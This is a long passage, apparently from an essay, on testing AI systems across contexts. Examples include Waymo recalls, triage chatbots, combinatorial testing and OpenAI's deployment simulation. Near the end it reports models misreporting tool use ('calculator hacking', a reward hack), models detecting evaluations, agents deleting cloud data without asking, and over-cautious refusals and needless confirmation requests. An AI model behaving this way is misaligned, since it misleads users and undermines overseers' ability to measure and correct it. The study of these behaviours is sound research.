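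The update didn't end the problem. Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's cars had 11 more incidents involving closed lanes (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). In one, on 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 in California (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California barred the cars from its freeways starting 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, the second time that year it had stopped them in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also issued a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, for which the only remedy as of 30 November was to keep the cars off freeways.

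The 82% reduction in injury crashes is good evidence about the cars' average safety, and the closed-lane incidents are good evidence of how they fail in a particular situation. According to Waymo, the autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would add nothing to a count of injury crashes. Even a very dangerous fault could have little effect on the average if it rarely came up. Suppose the cars met a closed freeway lane once every 100,000 miles, drove into every one, and injured someone one time in 100. Over 271 million miles they would enter 2,710 closed lanes and cause 27 more injury crashes, which would shrink the reduction only from 82% to 79%.

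The average crash rate over all roads is a reasonable guide for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi, but not for a road worker standing behind traffic cones. The worker's risk depends on how the cars behave in that one rare context, and nobody can calculate that risk from the average.

The spring incidents also show why counts of failures in a fleet are hard to interpret. The 13 entries took place on only three days, with five on one day and seven on another. All the cars run much the same software, so a layout of signs or cones that misleads one car may mislead every car that arrives that night. An estimate of how often the system mishandles closures may therefore gain little more from these 13 entries than from three independent observations.

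Other faults in Waymo's cars are also tied to particular situations. On faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane might slow down without stopping (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). The car could recognise the danger but did not respond to it properly on that type of road. Cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing, and Waymo reported in December 2025 that it had updated all the affected vehicles (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether that update had failed, since most of the violations came after it (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)).

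Waymo's filings don't include scores from the tests it ran before releasing these updates, so its cars' performance on construction closures in testing can't be compared with their performance on the road. The record supports the narrower conclusion that the tests before the June update did not reproduce the closures the cars met in October.

### The limits of field records

The great advantage of field observation over laboratory testing is that nobody has to guess the mix of contexts. It also reveals common, obvious faults quickly. OpenAI finished releasing its update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. But records of use lack the controls of an experiment, and they can mislead in different ways from laboratory tests.

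Some failures are never recorded. The 2026 sepsis study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so cases that both the tool and the doctors missed don't count as failures. It also left out patients who met the criteria within their first hour and had no blood count yet, because the tool can't give them a reliable score. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The people most harmed by a chatbot's flattery may be the least likely to complain. Waymo can notice failures more easily than most companies because it owns all its cars and other drivers sometimes film them.

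A system in use can also change the outcomes that its makers judge it by. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that turn a patient into a recorded case of sepsis, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and Currey's team considered this possibility and found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the new version arrived. The hospitals had also already been getting alerts from the old version. Both facts make a large distortion less likely, but only a silent trial, with the scores hidden from staff, would rule it out.

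Deployed systems meet real contexts, but the mix changes because users and companies choose it. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported 500 million active users. If one in 10,000 of them starts to use a model in a new way, that is 50,000 people, and a small A/B test could easily include none of them. Companies change the mix too. Since Waymo withdrew from freeways, its cars have had no chance to enter closed freeway lanes, so a fall in such incidents doesn't show whether the software has improved.

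In deployed systems, several things usually change at once. Waymo's June remedy improved how the cars recognised construction zones, changed their priorities and lowered their speed when they might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and made more remote staff help available. If the incidents had stopped, nobody could have told which change stopped them. The fleet also changed, as the June recall covered only cars with the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system and the November recall also covered the sixth. Comparing 13 incidents in spring with 11 in autumn therefore cannot establish that the remedy helped or that it failed completely, especially without knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period.

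Finally, some contexts are so rare that they haven't come up yet. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer's signals, and then something blocked its view of the officer. A tester might have thought to test hand signals, and perhaps blocked views, but would have had to test the two together.

Even a record as long as Waymo's 271 million miles can miss most rare situations. If there were 100 different odd situations, each arising on average once in a billion miles, the fleet would have met only about 24 of them so far. It would run into one of the 100 about once every ten million miles, and the chance that the next one would be new to the whole fleet is about three in four.

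## Listing the contexts and setting a standard for each

A developer can't wait for its users to run into every rare situation, so testers try to write the situations down beforehand. The full procedure has six steps:

1. State the conditions in which the system is meant to work.
2. List the factors that can vary within those conditions, and the settings of each.
3. Weight the resulting contexts by how often they arise and how much harm a failure would do.
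4. Set an acceptance criterion for each context.
5. Test the system in each context.
6. Restrict its use to the contexts in which it passed.

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot that tells people how urgently they need care. For the first step, the clinic might say that the chatbot serves residents of one state who write in English or Spanish, and that it never prescribes or changes a medicine. Within those limits, ten conditions might each be present or absent:

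- The patient is a child.
- The patient has a long-term illness.
- The patient takes other medicines.
- The user is asking for someone else.
- The user writes in Spanish.
- The message is hurried and full of typing errors.
- The message includes test results.
- A friend has said that it's probably nothing.
- The patient would have trouble getting to a doctor.
- The question comes late in a long conversation.

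Ten on-off conditions have 1,024 combinations. With 40 medical complaints, from sore throats to chest pain, that makes 40,960 contexts. Nobody could write a separate standard for each, so the clinic would merge contexts it expects to be alike, perhaps into 200 groups such as "child with breathing trouble". Merging assumes that one case can represent its group, which is a weak assumption for neural networks. The clinic therefore still has to vary the other conditions within each group.

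Three of the ten conditions come from the study of OpenAI's health service, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Its researchers varied the patient's race and gender and whether the case included a reassuring remark or an obstacle to getting care, and they wrote each case with and without test results. They sent 1,248 prompts in total, including extra scenarios on mental health and textbook emergencies. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* also mentions children's care, medication safety and languages other than English, which would each add contexts to the clinic's list.

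Including test results, which look like harmless extra information, had a large effect in some scenarios. When a user described suicidal thoughts and a method, the service showed its crisis message in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 with them. In another scenario, about a patient whose antidepressant had failed, the message appeared in 7 of 16 versions without results and in all 16 with them. Because the effects were opposite, a tester who measured only one scenario would have been misled about the other.

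The weights in the third step matter because an unweighted average depends on which contexts are on the list. The finding that the service recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies comes from 64 answers about two illnesses. It underrated the urgency of asthma attacks in 28 of 32 answers and of diabetic ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. The researchers counted four textbook emergencies separately, and the service underrated none of those in 128 answers. Giving all six illnesses equal weight would lower the figure to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the service fails in use, which depends on how many users have asthma attacks and how many have strokes.

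An average weighted by frequency and harm helps the clinic decide whether to offer the chatbot. But the risk to a patient in a rare context, like the risk to the road worker behind the traffic cones, depends on that context alone. The clinic therefore also needs a limit on failures in each context, however rare.

### Where testers get their lists

Makers of driverless cars call the list of contexts an operational design domain. It might restrict a car to certain streets, speeds below 45 miles per hour and weather without snow. Waymo narrowed this domain when it took its cars off freeways.

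ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design doesn't suit the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by improving or restricting the vehicle, and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard thus treats every list of scenarios as incomplete, which is more realistic than certifying that a car passed all its tests.

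The operational profile, which comes from software engineering, lists the situations a system will meet and how often each will occur. John Musa developed the method at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, where engineers could count how often customers used each function of a telephone exchange. Testers use the profile to divide their effort, and they can add tests for rare functions whose failure would be serious. Listing the situations is harder for a chatbot, whose users can type anything, than for a telephone exchange, which has a fixed set of functions.

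For systems that handle language, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a grid called CheckList. Its rows are capabilities, such as understanding negation, names or the order of events. Its columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the answer stays the same.
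- A directional test changes something that should matter and checks that the answer moves the right way.

The clinic could fill such a grid with its ten conditions. Translating a message into Spanish shouldn't change the advice, and adding "her lips are turning blue" should never make the advice less urgent. Neither test requires anyone to know the right advice for the original message, so both are easy to run on thousands of messages.

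Ribeiro and colleagues tried the grid on commercial programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive or negative. Changing a place name altered the Google program's rating too much in 20.8% of cases. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three programs failed 90% to 100% of the time. Another team used the grid to find new faults in its own commercial program of this kind, which had already been extensively tested and was in use by customers. In a separate trial, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many faults. The programs date from 2019, so the failure rates are out of date, but a grid probably still helps testers find more faults.

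People still have to think of what goes into the grid. Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Testing*, used a language model to do this. The usual automatic method searches a dataset for any group on which a system does badly, which produces many false alarms. Among 1,000 groups with no real problem, about 50 would look significantly different at the usual 5% threshold.

In their method, a language model reads a description of the task and the data, suggests groups for which the system is likely to fail, and gives a reason for each. A program turns each suggestion into a condition, such as "aged 72 or over", which is then checked against the data. In one medical dataset, the model suggested that a predictor would do worse for elderly patients and for patients with several illnesses. The data supported the first suggestion, with a difference of 19 percentage points in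 accuracy, but not the second.

On prostate cancer data, accuracy for the top group this method found differed by 37 points from accuracy for everyone else. The best of six data-only searches found a group with a 26-point difference. When Rauba and colleagues left out the check against data, their method's difference fell to 17 points, so the language model's guesses weren't good enough alone. The team also deliberately damaged a predictor's output for some of five groups and counted how many of the damaged groups each method missed.

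| Damaged groups | Missed by the language-model method | Missed by the best data-only search |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0% | 5% |
| Two of five | 5% | 40% |
| Three of five | 38% | 68% |

A hundred suggestions cost less than half a dollar, so there is little reason not to ask for them. But the researchers designed the method for tables with meaningful column names, not for text or pictures, and it can refute a suggestion only if the dataset contains enough people in that group. If a context is missing from the data, testers can use the suggestion only to decide what to collect. A language model may also be more likely to suggest groups that people often write about, such as the elderly, than factors that nobody has connected with failure.

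### Deciding what counts as acceptable

Doctors often consider two levels of urgency reasonable for the same case, so the acceptance criterion for the clinic's chatbot may need to allow more than one correct answer. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, three physicians classified each case on a four-level scale, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. For half of the 60 main cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. For suspected appendicitis, for example, they accepted sending the patient either to the emergency department or to a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

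By the study's own standard, the friend's reassuring remark affected the advice but rarely made it wrong. In the borderline cases, the remark raised the number of answers that shifted towards less urgent care from 8 in 240 to 32 in 240. But only 3 of all 480 borderline answers were less urgent than the physicians allowed, so at least 29 of those 32 were still acceptable. In the clear-cut urgent cases, the remark made no significant difference.

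A criterion also needs to limit how often the chatbot recommends more care than necessary, or one that sent everyone to the emergency department would pass. When the right answer was to monitor the problem at home and the message included no test results, the service recommended seeing a doctor in 95% of its answers. The clinic might tolerate more of these errors than missed emergencies, but it has to specify how many.

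The scale itself can create failures. The study required the service to answer with one of four letters and not to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used their own asthma case to test how much this mattered for five other models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 runs with letters and 25 with free answers, while two Claude models recommended it in all 25 runs with either format.

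Free answers didn't always do better. In a second experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the original 60 cases, rewritten as patients might put them. Accuracy was 78.7% with free answers and 81.8% with the original prompt. On the four emergency cases, 50% of free answers advised too little urgency, compared with 17% of answers in the original format. All the free answers marked as too little urgency had recommended same-day care. The scale has no letter for same-day care, and the language models judging the answers scored it as "within 24 to 48 hours" instead of "now".

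Whether same-day care is soon enough for ketoacidosis is a medical question, and it shouldn't be decided by the difference between two letters on a scale. Doctors may also disagree on the answer. A physician re-examined 15 of the models' answers, most of them hard to score, and chose a level within the study's accepted range for only six. This is one person's view of a small, deliberately hard sample, but it suggests that whether a chatbot passes could depend on which doctors wrote the criterion.

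For a system that takes actions, the criterion may have to cover the method as well as the result. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, compare two negotiators who get the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. If the clinic let its chatbot book appointments, a chatbot that exaggerated the patient's symptoms would pass a test that checked only whether the patient got an early appointment.

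### Covering combinations with few tests

Once the clinic has a criterion, it can test its ten conditions. Changing one condition at a time takes 11 tests but misses harmful combinations. A covering array tests many more combinations with little extra work. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, print one with 13 tests for ten on-off conditions. Any three conditions, such as a child, a message in Spanish and test results, can be present or absent in eight ways, and each of the eight appears in at least one of the 13 tests.

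So few tests are enough because each one covers many combinations. Ten conditions form 120 groups of three, so a single test covers 120 of the 960 three-way combinations. The 11 tests that change one condition at a time cover only half of the 960, but 13 tests with better-chosen settings cover them all. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* points out that any set of tests covers some share of the combinations, so the clinic could measure which ones its existing prompts cover and add tests for the rest.

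Adding factors requires relatively few extra tests, but adding settings to each factor or covering larger combinations requires many more. For 20 factors with five settings each, Kuhn and colleagues needed 444 tests to cover every three-way combination and 3,019 to cover every four-way combination. Going from 20 to 30 factors raised the four-way total by only 24%.

Covering arrays work well for ordinary software because its faults usually involve few factors. In a NASA database, a single factor triggered 67% of the failures. Combinations of at most two accounted for 93%, and combinations of at most three for 98%. The researchers compared four kinds of software, including medical devices and a web browser, and found no failure that needed more than six factors. They also tested part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which other researchers had planted faults. Covering all pairs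 of its 12 inputs exposed 53% of the faulty versions, and covering combinations of up to five exposed all of them.

Kuhn and colleagues call these results suggestive rather than conclusive, but the way people write software gives a good reason to expect the pattern. Programmers write conditions such as "if the account is new and the transfer is above $10,000", and few such conditions involve eight things at once. Nobody writes the conditions inside a neural network, so this reason doesn't apply to it.

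### When many conditions each add a little

Suppose each of the ten conditions has one setting that pushes the chatbot slightly towards bad advice, and the pushes add up. The advice stays good with up to seven harmful settings and becomes bad with eight or more. The tester doesn't know which settings are harmful, so any of the 1,024 combinations could be the one with all ten harmful settings.

A test reveals this fault if it matches the pattern in at least eight of the ten conditions. For any test, one pattern matches in all ten conditions, 10 patterns differ in one, and 45 differ in two, so each test can detect 56 of the 1,024 possible patterns. Thirteen tests detect at most 13 × 56 = 728 patterns and miss at least 296, or 29%. They miss more if two tests detect some of the same patterns.

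If all combinations were equally common, this fault would make the chatbot give bad advice in 56 of every 1,024 conversations, or 5.5%. Yet the clinic could cover every three-way combination, find no fault and conclude that its conditions don't interact.

With ten conditions, the remedy needs few tests in principle. Catching every possible pattern takes at least 19 (1,024 divided by 56, rounded up). With 30 conditions, of which at least 24 have to match, the minimum rises to 1,398, and real conversations differ in far more than 30 ways. The example is also unfavourable to covering arrays because all the conditions matter equally. If two or three had most of the influence, as a few pathways do when a language model recalls a familiar fact, 13 tests would have a good chance of exposing the fault.

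Another approach is to test small combinations of changes and predict the results for larger ones. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) did this with four image systems and one language system. For handwritten digits, they varied the brightness, zoom and blur of the pictures, each at six levels including "none", which gives 216 combinations. They tested the 91 that changed at most two of these and predicted the results for the other 125.

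If the changes acted independently, multiplying the results for each change would predict the result for all of them together. A system that stays right on 90%, 80% and 70% of pictures under three separate changes would be right on about 50% under all three. Because changes often don't act independently, Arif and colleagues trained a second program, which combines many decision trees, to learn from the small tests how the changes interact.

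More than 90% of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true value, although that count includes the combinations it had learned from. It had not learned from any combinations in which all three changes were severe, and for those its estimate of average accuracy was off by up to 11 points. Arif and colleagues found the largest errors for handwritten digits and traffic signs, where severe changes combined less predictably.

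Prediction may work better than a covering array when weak effects build up gradually, because average accuracy can start to fall before the worst combination appears. An estimate that may be wrong by 10 points is useful for deciding where to test next, but it can't support a claim that the clinic's chatbot fails less than 1% of the time.

Some researchers have tried to avoid lists of conditions by measuring coverage inside the network. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that at least one test has activated. Sun, Huang and colleagues note in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a few inputs from the training data can bring neuron coverage to 100%. In principle, two inputs are enough if the second activates every unit that the first left off. But 100 units can be on or off in about 10³⁰ combinations, and a fault may occur in one that the tests never produced.

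Sun and colleagues propose stricter measures, such as whether the tests have shown that each unit can, by itself, change a unit in the next layer. These measures helped the team find adversarial examples, but the clinic still can't use them to check whether it has tested the case of a worried parent writing in Spanish.

### How many tests each context needs

A covering array may test a combination only once. That is enough for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but a chatbot may answer the same message well one time and badly the next. If it gives bad advice 5% of the time in some context, a single test there has a 95% chance of missing the problem.

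By the exact version of the rule of three, the clinic needs 299 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in a context is below 1%. For 200 contexts, it needs 59,800 tests. The messages in each context must also be a varied sample of what people write there.

Even 59,800 tests don't support a claim about all 200 contexts together. If the chatbot failed 1% of the time in every context, each context would still have a 5% chance of passing, so about ten of the 200 would pass by luck. To make a joint claim, the clinic can divide the 5% risk of error equally among the contexts, allowing 0.025% for each. It then needs 826 tests per context without a failure, or 165,200 in all. If a doctor took two minutes to mark each answer, the marking would take about 5,500 hours, nearly three years of full-time work.

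Requiring a perfect record also rejects some good systems. A chatbot that failed 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the allowed rate, would fail at least once in 299 tests about a quarter of the time, so it would be rejected in about 52 of the 200 contexts. The clinic could decide beforehand to allow one failure in 473 tests, which supports the same claim that the failure rate is below 1%. The good chatbot would pass that test 92% of the time.

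Weighting contexts by harm can reduce the number of tests much more. Suppose 20 of the 200 contexts involve possible emergencies. The clinic could make the joint claim of less than 1% for those, which takes 597 tests each, and a separate claim of less than 5% for each of the other 180, which takes 59. The total is 22,560 tests, less than a seventh of the 165,200. The reduction comes entirely from accepting a weaker standard in 180 contexts, so the clinic needs to be right that those contexts are harmless.

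### Who sets the limits of use

Utah has put a version of the whole procedure into practice. According to Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, it is the first American state to let an AI chatbot, made by Doctronic, renew prescriptions without a doctor.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reads much like an operational design domain. It allows 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed, and rules out new prescriptions, controlled or addictive substances and changes of treatment. Doctronic limited the pilot to 191 common drugs. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, patients must verify that they are in Utah, and the chatbot is designed to pass uncertain cases to doctors.

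Autonomy comes in stages, which two sources describe differently. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, and then 10% of later ones. Healthesystems says doctors check decisions for the first 250 patients beforehand and for the next 1,000 afterwards. The difference affects how much the reviews reveal about error rates. If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals of one category, they could say with 95% confidence that the error rate in that category was below about 1.2%. If 250 patients were instead spread evenly over 191 drugs, most drugs would get one or two renewals, which would show almost nothing about any of them.

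After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage, in which doctors reviewed the chatbot's decisions (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). In the first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved.

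The scoring behind the 97% figure favors the system. A second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved, so this review could raise the score but never lower it. A renewal that the first doctor wrongly approved would have counted as correct. A fairer check would also have a second doctor review a random sample of the approved renewals.

The chatbot declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and the reviewing doctors considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. Fierce Healthcare quotes one of the founders as saying the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may well be the right response, but the doctors checked approvals from the more cautious version. A looser version would approve cases that the earlier one declined, and those approvals would need separate testing.

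Someone has to decide whether a 1% error rate is acceptable, because statistics can only establish whether the rate is below 1%. In Utah, several bodies had a claim to make that decision. State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April called for its immediate suspension. The AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

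The office reported no serious safety incidents in its own update, about three months into the pilot. An outside team that attacked the system had found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm "to typical users". That criterion covers one context, ordinary use, and a board of doctors could reasonably ask for another that covers confused or desperate patients. The doctors who scored the system also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. It would be better for someone with no stake in the result to set the criterion before the first test.

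### Noticing an untested context

A restriction works only if something enforces it. Doctronic's limits are fairly easy to enforce, because an ordinary program can check a patient's location and look up a drug in a list. The clinic chatbot's limits are harder to enforce, because a user may never mention that the patient is a child. One remedy is to ask every user for the patient's age before the conversation starts, so that an ordinary program can check it.

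Developers can use a novelty detector for conditions that nobody can list on a form. This program compares each input with those from testing and flags it if it looks unfamiliar. Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of conversations are outside the tested contexts, and the detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the others. In 10,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. The clinic's nurses would have to take 590 conversations over from the chatbot, and five patients in untested contexts would still get its advice.

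A combination of conditions can also be new even when each condition is familiar. Waymo's car had obeyed a police officer's hand signals before something blocked its view, and a detector that looked for unfamiliar objects might have found none. A log of the combinations covered in testing would help if the system could detect which conditions it was in.

Developers could also have the network hand over whenever it is unsure, but a network can be confidently wrong. In the model with 10,000 weak features, the harmful shift moved the average total to the wrong side of zero but left it as far from zero as before, so the classifier was nearly always wrong and just as confident.

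That model's strong feature would reveal the problem. If it is right 95% of the time and errs independently of the weak features, it disagrees with them in about 7% of cases before the shift and about 93% afterwards. A monitor should therefore rely on evidence different from that used by the system it monitors, as Bloomfield and Rushby's layers of protection are meant to do.

The alarm also has to trigger a safe fallback. The chatbot can pass a patient to a nurse, but a car that detects an unfamiliar closure at 60 miles per hour can't just switch off. Sifakis says safety-critical systems need a failure rate of around one in 100 million hours, and argues that AI components alone can't currently guarantee it. Such systems need a fallback that still works if the network fails.

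None of these methods completes the list. During a trial, the clinic's staff could assign each real conversation to one of the 200 contexts and count those that fit none. If 60 of 3,000 didn't fit, about 2% of use would be outside the list, and the staff could read those 60 and add the missing contexts. But a conversation can fit a listed context and still contain a factor that nobody listed. A list for DeepSeek's coding model might well have included industrial control systems, and a tester would have filed the prompt about Tibet there without treating Tibet as a separate factor.

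## Forecasting from replayed user conversations

Testers who can't list every context can take contexts from real use. A developer with a chatbot in service has records of what people typed, including the topic, the wording, the spelling mistakes and the earlier messages in each conversation. If some users write code for a plant in Tibet, a large enough random sample will include them even if no tester thought of that case.

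In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe deployment simulation, a method OpenAI uses to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. They replay past user conversations through a model the company has not yet released and count how often it misbehaves. After release, they can check the forecast against the real rate.

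Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to explain a lease, read the answer, and then asked whether the landlord could keep the deposit. To forecast the behaviour of the next model, GPT-5.4, the researchers would go through these steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, such as the question about the deposit. Keep the conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
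2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list, fix the instructions that a grading model uses to recognise each kind, and calculate how often each occurs.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the rates.

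Fixing the instructions early keeps the researchers from adjusting a definition once they know the outcome. Random sampling also roughly preserves the mix of people asking questions. If relatives ask 10% of the questions about medicines during actual use, they will ask about 10% of those in the test.

### Forecasts for three new models

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to inventing tool results. They forecast the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight, and the rates for GPT-5.4 before looking at the actual figures.

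They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from OpenAI's existing suite of difficult prompts, real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The suite covers only nine kinds of forbidden content. The other forecast assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

For those nine kinds, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the prompts could only predict no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7, or in 17 and 16 of 24 if small changes count too. Much of the simulation's advantage therefore came from one topic on which the prompts had become too easy.

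Across all three forecasts, predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be predicted as about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. These figures are less impressive than they seem, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model, and any forecast that gets the broad order right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change, and both have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

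The table first lists three kinds of misbehaviour that the simulation forecast more accurately than the assumption of no change did, then three that it forecast less accurately. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
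| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change, but it did not. It scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds but slightly worse on average, with a p-value of 0.66. If neither forecast were better, chance would give the simulation a result at least this good about two times in three.

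The researchers point out that the simulation had a smaller error than the "no change" forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the cases that mattered most. It did better for only three of the other nine. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and picking out the large changes afterwards selects the cases in which "no change" was a bad forecast. A developer also needs to know which predicted changes to believe. The simulation predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth.

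The only forecasts the team registered before a release, on 6 March 2026 ahead of GPT-5.4, did not significantly beat either of the simpler methods. In April, after the release but before looking at the real rates, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts. They later found an error in each of the two comparisons and corrected both, although each correction made their method look worse. The simulation's final advantage over the difficult prompts has a p-value of 0.047, which they say readers should not treat as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. Their openness about these problems makes the favourable results easier to trust.

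### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator and then acts as though it had searched the web. Users who believe it did search may trust the answer more than they should. OpenAI classes the behavior as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training in a way its developers didn't intend.

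Calculator hacking is the best evidence both for and against deployment simulation. After replaying older conversations with GPT-5.1, the team concluded that their automated search would have found the fault before release. The older conversations didn't need to contain any examples of it, because the new model produced it in reply to ordinary messages. A replay can therefore reveal a fault that nobody has thought to test for. But this is a single, fairly common fault, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

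For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies. The actual rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

An error like this can arise because users' conversations changed or because the simulated surroundings, such as the browser, differed from the real ones. To separate the two causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. These came from the right period, so any remaining gap from the real rate had to come from the surroundings. The researchers could also measure the effect of the conversations alone by comparing this replay with the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations.

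The team found that with perfect surroundings, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Since the two errors multiply, the surroundings must account for a factor of at least eight for calculator hacking. The team suspect this was mainly because they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, a problem they say they have since fixed.

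If they are right, this is good news for the method, because a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. It is also an example of context sensitivity, since the same model, continuing conversations from the same source, misbehaved at least eight times as often in one technical setting as in another. The study doesn't identify the detail responsible, which could be as simple as a difference in how the browser tool worked.

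The choice of conversations to replay still matters. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was deployed than it did from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. The researchers sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

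### Does a replay look like a test?

A replay should contain few cues that it is a test. Williams's team checked this with GPT-5.2 by comparing real conversations, replays and tests for scheming, which means secretly working against the developer's wishes.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Replays | Scheming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown the transcript and asked, calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% |
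| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| The reasoning considers how someone will grade or monitor the answer | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

On all three measures, the replays were far closer to real use than to the tests. Ordinary benchmarks for programming and mathematics were also easy to spot, mostly from their format, such as exam-style questions. The replay results are strong evidence that this method solves most of the problem for plain chat, at least for this model.

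An agent that edits files and sends messages is harder to replay. The files may have changed since the original task, and an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the damage its developer wants to forecast. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

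They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of this extra information, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that one judge couldn't tell the runs apart, but a more capable model working inside the simulation might notice more.

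Later figures suggest this concern is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work.

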